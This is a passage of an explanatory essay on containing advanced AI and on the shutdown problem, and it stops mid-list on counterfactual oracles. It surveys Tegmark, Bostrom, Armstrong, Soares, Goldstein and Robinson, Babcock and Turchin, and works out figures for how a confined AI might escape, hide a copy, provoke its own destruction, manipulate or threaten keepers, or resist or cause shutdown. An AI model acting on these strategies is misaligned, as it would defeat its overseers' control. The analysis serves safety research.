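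Prometheus has many advantages in the story. Its disks hold much of the world's data, including videos of Steve's wife, and it can imitate her almost perfectly. Tegmark tells readers to take such scenarios with a grain of salt, and the story is not evidence of how often a real keeper would behave like Steve.

He also supposes that the Omegas have given Prometheus a good goal, to help humanity flourish as fast as possible. He compares Prometheus to an adult locked in a cell by kindergartners who want the adult's help. The adult would try to get out, because the children's rules slow everything down. Bostrom likewise thought that friendly systems might devise escape plans as they grew more confident in their own judgement. So a laboratory that believes its system is well-meaning still has reason to check what people carry out.

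Hardware can also leave the building for ordinary reasons. A laboratory may sell an old machine, return it to the manufacturer or reuse it for another project, and anything the system has stored on it goes with it. Babcock and colleagues say that disconnecting a computer from all networks isn't enough, because it doesn't protect the test data or the hardware from tampering. They want a container to support a secure reset that returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test. The keepers need to carry out the reset with equipment the system has never controlled, since a machine suspected of tampering can't be relied on to confirm that it is clean. If they can't be sure the reset worked, they may do better to destroy the hardware than to let it leave.

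### Placed where nobody can reach it

A system might also get people to put it somewhere they can't easily switch it off. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might find refuge in a rogue state's data centre. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, considers a refuge off Earth and thinks it might make conflict less likely.

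Potapov starts from a model by another researcher, Saklakov, in which an agent under human control has some chance of being shut down at each step. The agent can accept a one-time loss to seize control and remove that risk. Potapov adds another option, in which the agent cooperates with people while it helps to build industry in space, perhaps on Mars. The machines there at first depend on Earth for precision parts, but over decades they come to make more of what they need. As they do, people's power to shut the agent down declines without conflict.

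Potapov gives no figures, but some invented ones show how this could change the agent's choice. Suppose a year of operation is worth 1, each later year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting the agent down each year. Staying under their control for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Operating with no risk of shutdown is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the agent gains by seizing control if it loses less than about 50 in doing so. But if the risk will disappear after thirty years, because the agent will by then have its own industry on Mars, waiting is worth about 77, and the agent gains by seizing control only if it loses less than about 23.

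In practice, the agent might lose more than this in a fight while it still needs parts from Earth, which strengthens Potapov's case. Potapov does not assume that the agent is benevolent, and accepts that designers would still need to give it good goals even if it had a way off Earth. Potapov also concedes that long robotic missions tend to need looser supervision.

For people trying to contain a system, this is a very slow escape that they would assist. They would approve each launch, and probably no single launch would end their control. Potapov hopes the years of cooperation would give them more time for oversight. That time would be valuable if they used it to find out what the system was aiming at, but, as with any patient system, they couldn't learn this from thirty years of good behaviour. A more dependable precaution would be to make some essential part only on Earth. The builders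 would be under constant pressure to give this up, since the project's purpose is independence.

### When being destroyed would help

Cutting the power would work well against a system that exists in one place and tries to keep running, but it might suit a system that exists in several places or doesn't need to survive. People who doubt that confinement is difficult often point out that keepers can always cut the power. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that the reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to this option, since people could shut down the power station if necessary.

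*Is the default outcome doom?*, the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, seems to contain the earliest clear statement outside fiction that a system might get itself terminated on purpose. Bostrom imagines an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a new design that has a similar utility function. The AI may not mind being terminated, because the next system will pursue the same goals. It might even malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the remains believe they have learnt something valuable about AI and trust the next system more.

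Bostrom writes of terminating the AI but doesn't mention destroying its hardware, so he only implies that a system might provoke its keepers into doing that. *Can we just pull the plug?* adds that by the time operators notice an escape attempt, the AI may already have code running elsewhere. It doesn't suggest that the AI would want them to destroy the original. But if a copy exists outside, the system could benefit if destroying the original convinces the keepers that the danger is over.

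Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to having a free version of itself, 10 to having only a confined version and 0 to having no version at all. It has already got a copy out, and its keepers have begun to suspect something. If the original keeps running, they will go on looking and have a 60 per cent chance of finding and deleting the copy, leaving only the confined original. The expected value of staying is therefore 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. If the system provokes the keepers into destroying the machine, they will also destroy much of the evidence, and most of the staff will go back to other work. The chance that they find the copy falls to 20 per cent, so the expected value of destruction is 0.8 × 100 = 80.

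Destruction gains the system 34 if it has an outside copy, but without one, staying is worth 10 and destruction is worth 0, so the system would lose all 10 by being destroyed.

A backup or a successor can also change the result. Suppose the keepers have a 90 per cent chance of restoring a backup after the destruction. If they put it in an equally strong container, the system has gained nothing. But if the original container is in ruins and they use a spare, from which the system has a 30 per cent chance of getting free, destruction is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10), or about 33. Now suppose the laboratory will build a successor only if it loses the present system. The successor has a 50 per cent chance of sharing the present system's goal, and if it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that the developers trust it enough to release it.

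| Situation | Value of staying | Value of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| No copy, backup or successor | 10 | 0 |
| Copy outside, and the search slackens after the destruction | 46 | 80 |
| Copy outside, and the search continues as before | 46 | 40 |
| Backup restored under the same guard | 10 | 9 |
| Backup restored under a weaker guard | 10 | 33 |
| Successor that may share the goal | 10 | 23 |

The numbers also hold only if the system can be sure of provoking its keepers and knows how they will react. A mistake about either could be fatal, and a system that wrongly believed its copy was still running would lose everything it valued.

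Some goals don't require the system to survive. Suppose its only aim is that a city should build a certain bridge. Once construction has started, the city may finish the bridge even if the system is no longer running. Destroying the system would then do little to hinder its goal, and might even help if further questions would reveal a flaw in the design. A system whose main goal is to be shut down is a special case, which some designers have proposed as a safety measure. But most of the goals in these arguments, such as calculating pi or winning at chess, need someone or something to carry on the work. A system with such a goal would defeat it by provoking its own destruction if no copy or successor exists and nobody will restore a backup.

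### What a request for destruction tells the keepers

A confined system might ask its keepers to destroy it. The calculation shows why this request would not prove that the system is safe, even if it seems to care nothing for its own survival. The request would not have to be a trick, either. The system might have learnt to copy human expressions of despair, or it might honestly judge that it is dangerous.

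Suppose that one system in a hundred is a plotter, with both a hostile plan and a copy outside. Suppose also that half of the plotters would ask for their hardware to be destroyed, and that 2 per cent of the other systems would ask for their own reasons. Out of 10,000 systems, 50 plotters and 198 others would ask, so about one request in five would come from a plotter. That is twenty times the original rate and a good reason to look for a copy, even though most requests would not be part of a plot. If plotters were no more likely to ask than other systems, a request would not change the keepers' estimate.

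The keepers should decide whether to destroy the hardware based on evidence such as whether any copies exist and whether the machine is doing harm, rather than follow a fixed rule for answering its requests. A system with a copy outside could end their search by asking for destruction if they always agreed. If they always refused, a system trying to keep running could make the same request, expecting them to say no.

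The keepers can often pause the system while they investigate. Turning off the power stops the program and leaves its disks for investigators, but erases whatever was only in working memory. Saving the whole state first would preserve that evidence, but would also create another copy to guard. If the machine is attacking something, they should stop it at once, even if that evidence is lost.

### Backups, and the search after the shutdown

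The keepers need to know where every backup is before they destroy anything. A restored backup should go into a container at least as strong as the original, even if the laboratory has to wait months for a new one. A backup from the day before a deliberate fault contains much the same program, with the same reasons to cause the fault again. An organisation that keeps its models' weights indefinitely, as Anthropic has promised to do for its public models, can't count on destruction to end the problem and has to guard the stored weights for as long as they exist.

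If there may be a copy outside, the most important precaution is to keep searching for it after the shutdown. Let *s* be the chance that the keepers find the copy while the original is running, and *q* the chance that they find it after destroying the original. With the values used above, staying is worth 100 − 90*s* and destruction is worth 100 − 100*q*, so destruction is better for the system only if *q* is less than 0.9*s*. The keepers can therefore remove the motive without being certain of finding the copy, as long as they are about as likely to find it after the destruction as before. If they would delete the original as soon as they found the copy, staying is worth only 100 − 100*s*, and even a slightly lower chance of finding the copy after the destruction would give the system a reason to provoke them.

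A laboratory may struggle to keep searching with equal effort, because a destroyed machine looks like the end of an incident and managers will want to move the staff to other work. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AI companies already find reasons to dismiss warning signs, for example by saying that a test was contrived. The search is also harder once the machine is gone, so the laboratory should keep its logs in another building and record who worked on the system and what they connected to it. Investigators can then follow up anything that left the laboratory, including designs that people have built on the system's advice.

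Finding a copy late could be disastrous. One reader in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion imagined a hostile AI that had spread and could be stopped only by switching off all computers and networks for days. The reader expected this to bankrupt large companies, cause a depression lasting several years and kill millions of people. No one has tested that estimate, but it suggests why a few more months of investigation could be worthwhile.

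Investigators will have to examine what the system left behind, which is how Bostrom's reassuring malfunction could mislead them. If the evidence suggests a simple cause and an easy fix, the people designing the next system will be eager to believe it. Before they relax any rule because of that explanation, they should test it on systems that other teams have built independently.

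## From 2010: Machines made indifferent to their own destruction, or eager for it

A confined system has a reason to stop its keepers from destroying it if it can achieve its goals better by running, and a reason to provoke them into destroying it if its destruction would serve those goals better. Some designers have therefore tried to build a machine that is indifferent to being destroyed. Others have proposed machines whose main goal is to be shut down.

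### Explosives that the machine ignores

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a keeper with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of betrayal. The explosives may not help much, because an AI that plans to betray people will first try to take control of them, the detonator or the keeper.

Armstrong wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off. Designers could try to give being blown up the same value as a successful betrayal, but if they knew what value the AI put on betrayal, they would simply set that to zero. Armstrong's method works without this knowledge. The designers connect the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets them off. They then adjust the AI's utility function for every outcome in which the explosives work:

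new value = old value − average value if they work + average value if they fail.

Both averages cover only outcomes with the same history up to the measurement. If the AI expects 80 when the explosives fail and 5 when they work, each outcome in which they work gains 75. The average is 80 either way, so the AI gains nothing by cutting the wires.

A reader of Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* described the idea more simply. The altered AI acts as if it were certain the measurement would come out the other way, so it treats the explosives as duds. The discussion also includes a version for oracles, in which a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer before anyone sees it. An oracle with the same adjustment would act as if nobody would read its answers, so it would have no reason to choose them for their effect on its keepers.

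The AI could still betray its keeper, because the adjustment only removes its reason to deal with the explosives first. The keeper still has to notice the betrayal in time. Armstrong also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might drop the adjustment, for example because another agent had sworn to blow up any AI that had it.

### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, generalized the detonator problem. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they study the simplest correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any subsystems or successors it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should do its normal work.

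The second and third demands conflict unless the designers choose the value of shutdown carefully. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its keepers will press the button. The agent can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by deceiving them, or raise it to 90 per cent by alarming them. Either effort lowers the value of carrying on by 1.

| Value of shutdown | Expected value if it leaves the keepers alone | If it deceives them to avoid a press | If it alarms them into a press |
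|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutdown is worth 4 to the agent, it prevents shutdown, and if shutdown is worth 15, it provokes its keepers into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do deliberate harm to get someone to press it. With these numbers, the agent leaves its keepers alone if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating them, and if it loses nothing, shutdown must be worth exactly 10.

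Designers could reach 10 in the first case by adding a correction of 6 to the value of shutdown. But if the agent then won a lottery that made carrying on worth 50, it would again have a reason to protect itself. So the agent has to recalculate the correction for each action it considers:

correction = expected value of carrying on if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if somebody does.

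The correction is 6 in the first case and −5 in the second. With it, shutdown is worth as much to the agent as carrying on, whatever the agent does, so it won't give up even a little value to change the chance of the button being pressed.

The agent also won't give up any value to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes extra work, which lowers the value of the outcome to the agent by 0.1. If the agent does the work, carrying on is worth 9.9, and the correction makes shutdown worth 9.9 too. If it skips the work, carrying on is worth 10. A shutdown that leaves the cranes running might be worth −1,000, but the correction grows to 1,010 and raises that to 10 as well, so the agent skips the work.

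A confined program that is indifferent to being shut down could make a copy of itself. When its keepers press the button, the original stops without resistance, but it had no reason to spend effort making its copies or successors do the same.

The correction can even lead the agent to cause its own shutdown. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 if it isn't shut down. The correction makes shutdown worth the same amount, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

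*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, a repair that Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for two worlds, one in which the keepers press the button and one in which they don't, as if it couldn't affect which one occurs. The arm is then useless, because in the world without a press the coin still lands tails half the time. The agent also has a reason to make the cranes stop, because it also plans for the world in which somebody presses the button.

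However, causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its keepers well informed. Carey and Everitt also point out that an obedient agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If a hospital would lose power without the agent, the keepers may leave it running even when they fully understand the situation. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that people always be able to shut the agent down without ending up worse off.

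Soares and colleagues also considered penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to influence people that the penalties didn't cover. They compared the approach to adding a cooling element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

### Ideal agents that seek their own end

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a numerical reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of such an agent, which no real computer could run. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter asked how AIXI would treat its own death, which they defined as no longer receiving inputs or taking actions.

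The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death, so if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 per cent chance of dying at that step. A dead agent collects no rewards, so death has a value of zero, although nobody wrote that value into the design.

As a result, whether the agent does better by living or dying depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. An agent that receives 0.8 a day for ten days gets a total of 8, which is more than the 0 it would get by dying at once. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, its total falls to −2, and it does better by dying at once. In most models, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change behaviour, but it does here because the deductions stop when the agent dies.

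Martin and colleagues proved this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. An agent whose rewards are never negative avoids any action that means certain immediate death if it has a better option, while an agent whose rewards are always negative takes such an action whenever it can. A designer could produce the second kind by accident, such as by giving the agent a small penalty for every step to make it hurry.

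AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and it can learn only from histories in which it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at each step. After surviving twenty steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 11 per cent. It can never learn from its own death, which would be the strongest evidence of danger. But if it has always stayed away from a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping off would kill it.

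Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. The keepers wouldn't have to define a forbidden act or watch for it, but they would have to give the agent a fairly safe way to destroy itself, which Martin and colleagues acknowledged would be hard to design.

### A robot that lets a person decide

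An indifferent agent is designed not to care whether the button is pressed. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot instead gets useful information from a press. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has a possible action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

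For example, suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, and will allow the good action and stop the bad one, waiting for the person to decide is worth 6. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. It also has no reason to deceive the person, since that would make the person's decision less informative.

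If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 40 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure its action is good, *e* has to be below 5 per cent. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain should override anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

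They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *r* measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is less sure and the person's decisions follow the value more closely.

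So the robot leaves its switch alone if it aims at what the person wants, is uncertain what that is, and can expect the person to decide well enough. It must also have no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn this another way, and then decide for itself. They also found that a robot made less certain than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

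The first condition is probably the hardest to guarantee. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent whose makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it that they are unhappy. The agent might instead be uncertain only about which drugs make people feel most satisfied. It could then learn the answer and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing out those drugs.

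### The case for a machine that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and making shutdown hard to reach. Its keepers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open on its own only by breaking codes, and offer it access in exchange for work. The AI would do the work unless it learned to break codes, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off, and its keepers would find out about the new ability without anyone having come to harm. Keepers could also put the shutdown instructions on a website if an AI shouldn't go online, or put the button just outside the door if a robot shouldn't leave a room.

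Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Developers could define shutdown as computer use falling below a certain level, and train an AI by rewarding it each time it presses a button that shuts it down. But the AI might come to value pressing the button rather than being off, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

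The goal of shutting down also avoids a problem with Bostrom's paperclip maker, which might keep checking forever that it had made enough paperclips. Once a machine has shut down, it can't check anything. Before then, it can't easily conclude by mistake that it is already off, because it has to be running to consider the question.

Goldstein and Robinson mention the danger, however, that the machine might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off. Even a less extreme machine that regarded its copies this way would have a reason to attack its keepers' backups. If it wanted only a temporary shutdown, it might instead set up defences beforehand, so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

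### Frightening people into pressing the button

The main objection to shutdown-seeking AI comes from the second row of the table. A machine that values shutdown highly and can't reach the button has a reason to make people press it, and threats or harm might be the quickest way. In Goldstein and Robinson's own, milder example, an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off.

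They reply that the keepers can shut it down, learn from what happened and change the next version so that the AI gains less by misbehaving than by working. For example, they can punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, reducing the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but keeping that power just above the level that counts as off. If honest work gets the AI switched off tomorrow and threats leave it running for a month with little computing power, it does better by working.

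The keepers would have to follow this policy even when they are frightened. A laboratory can discourage most machines from making threats by promising to shut them down as soon as they make one, but the same promise rewards a shutdown-seeking machine for making a threat. If the machine is about to release something dangerous, the keepers will want it off at once, and it may count on that. A slow shutdown helps only if the keepers can reduce the machine's power quickly enough to stop the harm.

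Goldstein and Robinson's reply also depends on the first failure being small. If that failure is only disturbing pictures, the keepers can try again, but a machine that had learnt to use a weapon might start with a threat they couldn't recover from. Goldstein and Robinson accept that good enough barriers may be impossible for a superintelligence, but doubt that anyone could easily prove it.

They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only during development. Once developers had tested their methods on machines with this goal, they could use the same methods to build machines with more useful goals. The finished product would have no reason to frighten its users into switching it off, but it would no longer shut itself down if it gained a dangerous ability. The developers would also have to trust that methods that worked for one goal would work for another.

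### A button between two containers

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal into a two-layer container. The AI runs in a weak inner sandbox inside an outer one that is as strong as its builders can make it, with the shutdown button between the two. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly and without side effects, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't shut down. An AI that can break through only the inner sandbox can therefore reach the button but not the outside world.

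The builders have to make sure that the AI can use any dangerous ability it has to get out of the inner sandbox. Conitzer suggests a public website that releases the AI from the inner sandbox, or shuts it down, as soon as anyone visits. An AI that gains access to the internet can then shut itself down at once by visiting the site. The site also addresses the threats, because an AI that can manipulate people at all can probably get someone to open a web page, which is much easier than frightening them into destroying a machine. The builders could also set puzzles about what people are thinking, and make them easier than manipulating a real person.

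The website seems the better of the two ideas, because it makes the harmless way of using people the easiest one. It might work too well, since an AI with thousands of users could ask each of them to visit the page until one did. The AI would then be less useful, but no more dangerous. The puzzles require the builders to know in advance that any AI able to manipulate people can also solve the puzzles, and a persuasive AI might be bad at them.

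Conitzer lists the assumptions under which the design would guarantee safety. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a strictly weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI whose abilities lie between the two before they build a dangerous one. That AI must immediately press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If all this holds, nobody builds a dangerous AI. Conitzer doesn't expect the assumptions to hold reliably, and gives them mainly to show what could go wrong.

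The last assumption may be the least likely to hold. A company whose expensive new AI keeps switching itself off will want to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. After a few rounds, the inner sandbox may be so strong that an AI able to escape it is already dangerous. People might also come to depend on an AI that worked well for years and then suddenly reached the button. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

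The AI might also fail to press the button when it could. If its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might put off shutdown until it had finished its second goal, perhaps after making large changes to the world. It might even help other AI systems shut down first, reasoning that similar systems would then do the same for it.

### May a machine bring about its own shutdown?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would rule out all machines of this kind. In his version of the shutdown problem, published in 2024, the goal is to design agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reports that he proved three theorems showing that agents meeting modest-looking conditions often try to prevent a press, or sometimes to cause one, even when they must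 give something up to do so.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown but drops the ban on causing it. He doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson's machine breaks Thornley's rule whenever it tries to get someone to press the shutdown button, but it needn't break Thorstad's.

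Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's results, or tests on language models, show that it would be hard to stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. Roughly, according to one of the theorems, an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want may also object to defying them. This is a good reply if the agent cares, but Thornley was looking for a design that would work even if it didn't.

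One way to try to meet Thornley's whole demand is to train an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents choose roughly at random whether to extend the game, then collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers two, the trained agent averages one and a half, while an ordinary agent gets two. Thorstad objects that the loss has no limit, because the agent would choose at random even if the long game offered a thousand coins.

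Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a narrower ban. Their robot must never block a shutdown when it ought to shut down, or cause one when it ought to carry on. This would let a machine stop itself in an emergency, but somebody still has to decide when it ought to carry on.

Neither Thornley's rule nor Thorstad's distinguishes between the ways a machine might get its shutdown button pressed. A machine that controls a power station might find a dangerous fault in its own program and report it, expecting the engineers to switch it off. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to report broken safety measures, so they would presumably welcome this. The same machine might instead black out a city until someone pressed the button. Thornley's wording seems to forbid both the report and the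 blackout, while Thorstad's allows them. A rule that permitted honest reports but no lies, threats or harm would allow only the report, though designers would have to define manipulation well enough for a machine to follow the rule. Even then, a machine with a copy of itself outside could gain from an honest report that got it destroyed, so the engineers would still need to look for copies.

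## 2016 to 2021: Layered containers, formal boxes and an impossibility proof

Even a machine designed to be indifferent to its shutdown button needs a container while its makers test it. Babcock and colleagues wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) with this stage in mind. They thought earlier proposals, such as Yampolskiy's narrow channels and Christiano's encryption, were too burdensome for a competitive project, so they looked for less demanding measures that would still reduce the risk.

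Their *Super Mario* program shows why a test may need containment even if the program's goal is only a game. Once it is running its own code on a server, it might discover the internet, where there is far more computing power and "other games of Mario suffering from low scores". Babcock and colleagues warn that such tests may themselves be unsafe, because the program may already have broken out by the time the developers learn from a test that it can. They also expected a system that knows about a test to try to pass it, even if it lacks the property the testers are looking for, so a container has to protect the test results as well as the outside world.

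### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues list six requirements:

1. The container blocks unintended inputs and outputs. These include radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything a system could store during one test and read in the next.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, so that the system can't write its own record.
3. It supports reliable checks, including tripwires that the system can't remove or study in detail.
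4. It makes tests repeatable. Given the same inputs and the same random seed, the program does exactly the same thing.
5. It allows a secure reset, so the system must never be able to rewrite the software built into the hardware.
6. It stops separate tests from communicating, even if they share a machine.

The fourth requirement is especially useful against a system that behaves well when it suspects a test. If the system does something odd, the developers can replay the run with extra instruments attached. The system can't tell the replay from the original as long as the instruments don't change its inputs. But a replay can only explain what the system did, so the developers still don't know how it would react to something new.

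No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues suggested building a container from existing tools in layers, so that a system could attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. Detectors in the outer layers would watch for break-ins, and the developers could shut the system down before it got any further. (AI agents would put layers of this kind to the test in 2026.)

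Detecting escape attempts matters as much as blocking them. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 20 per cent chance of success. A system that can keep trying will eventually get through any number of layers. If the developers catch half of its failed attempts and shut it down when they do, its chance of getting through one layer falls to one in three, and its chance of getting through three independent layers is one in 27, or about 4 per cent.

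This calculation assumes the system must go through the layers in order. Babcock and colleagues warned that its outputs might let it gain control at a much higher level without breaking the layers in between. One such route is through an administrator who reads the system's messages and can change every layer.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

The safest container isn't always the best choice, because people may refuse to use it. Babcock and colleagues set out the options in their 2017 *Guidelines*:

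| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much trouble as using a software library | Firewalls, ordinary sandboxes, filters on the data the system receives |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Specialised hardware, outside supervisors who practise with drills, stopping the system from building up knowledge of its researchers |
| Heavy | A severe loss of usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, running under encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

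A laboratory in a race with others would fall behind if it chose heavy containment. Researchers who don't expect a breakthrough won't accept even moderate inconvenience, so light containment is meant for them. It probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence, but it might hold a weaker system long enough for a team to notice that it had built something unexpected. A container that is too awkward to use can also be dangerous, because a researcher may disable an essential part to get around a limitation.

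The *Guidelines* also recommend keeping certain information from the system, such as personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for its own hardware. The researchers chose everything the system learned from, so this information seemed easier to keep secret than most. But researchers who want to teach a system what people value have to tell it a great deal about people, which would also help it manipulate them.

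Careful screening and training can make the keepers more reliable, but Babcock and colleagues add that these few people might then face extremely clever trickery. The stakes would put them under stress, which leads to mistakes, and a laboratory with a working system would attract spies. People who merely work nearby need warnings about actions whose risks aren't obvious. Even an alarm could carry a message from the system, so the *Guidelines* suggest that tripwires may have to hide the details of what set them off. Developers who can't see why an alarm went off will then find it even easier to dismiss as false.

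### A container modelled on a nuclear power station

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected dozens of containment ideas and arranged them in four levels of defence, like those of a nuclear power station:

- The physics of a well-designed reactor prevents it from exploding like a bomb. For an AI, the first level is a design and a set of goals that fail safely.
- Detectors in a reactor notice a rise in neutrons and drop in rods that stop the reaction. The second level for an AI is a set of circuit breakers that stop it at the first sign of disobedience or unauthorised self-improvement.
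- A concrete building holds in most of the radioactivity after an accident. The third level is the box itself.
- An exclusion zone and iodine tablets protect people if the building fails. The fourth level consists of ways to stop an AI that has already got out, such as starting a second AI with more resources to hunt it.

Turchin expects little of the third level. He thinks a laboratory that needs the box has probably already failed, and that the box might offer a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI. He has more hope for the second level, because of a point he credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An AI can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so that decision might be visible, perhaps for only a millisecond. A simpler program would therefore have to read a protected copy of the AI's reasoning and stop the AI automatically. This works only if an outsider can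 read the reasoning, and Turchin concedes that neural networks are mostly opaque and that a system might act against people without ever forming a readable plan.

His rules for operators resemble those of a power station or an airliner. No one person can release the AI, and a supervisor watches each operator. Messages and actions take effect only after a delay, which gives people time to think. Nobody carries disks in or out. A simple program monitors the operators for drowsiness and changes in emotion, and any attempt to manipulate them into opening the box shuts the AI down. The power could also shut off automatically unless people confirm every hour that it should stay on.

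Turchin argues for having many defences because their chances of failure multiply. If four independent levels each fail one time in ten, all four fail together only one time in 10,000. Even thirty poor measures, each of which fails nine times in ten, would all fail together only about 4 per cent of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the levels failing independently. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI wins over someone who can switch off all four levels, the chance of total failure rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. Turchin mentions a similar objection from Yudkowsky, who opposed multiplying many small probabilities in this way. A capable enough agent may get through every level or find a route that avoids them all.

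Repeated use also adds risk. If each question put to an oracle has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of asking 1,000 questions safely, but only a 37 per cent chance of asking 10,000. Turchin therefore suggests using a powerful system as seldom as possible. For example, people could ask it once to write a simpler program that searches for drugs, instead of asking it about each drug. They would need to understand that program before running it, since the system could have put something else in it.

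One of Turchin's ideas for the fourth level is a secret code that gives the AI the greatest possible reward and so makes it stop. The AI wouldn't resist, because it would want the code. Armstrong told him that an AI which guessed the code existed might do enough damage to force people to use it, much as a shutdown-seeking machine might.

Turchin thinks the whole system might hold an AI of roughly human ability for a limited number of uses, but not a superintelligence. He guesses that a machine equal to ten people working together would be manageable and one equal to a thousand would not. He also warns that a good container might encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments, and points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened while the staff were simulating an accident.

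### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Layered containers are meant for a machine that may want to get out. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) instead tried to remove an oracle's reason to persuade anyone. They made the worst-case assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would get it released, and that the oracle knows which. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer.

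Their counterfactual oracle works as follows, with a 1 per cent chance of erasure as an example:

1. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer.
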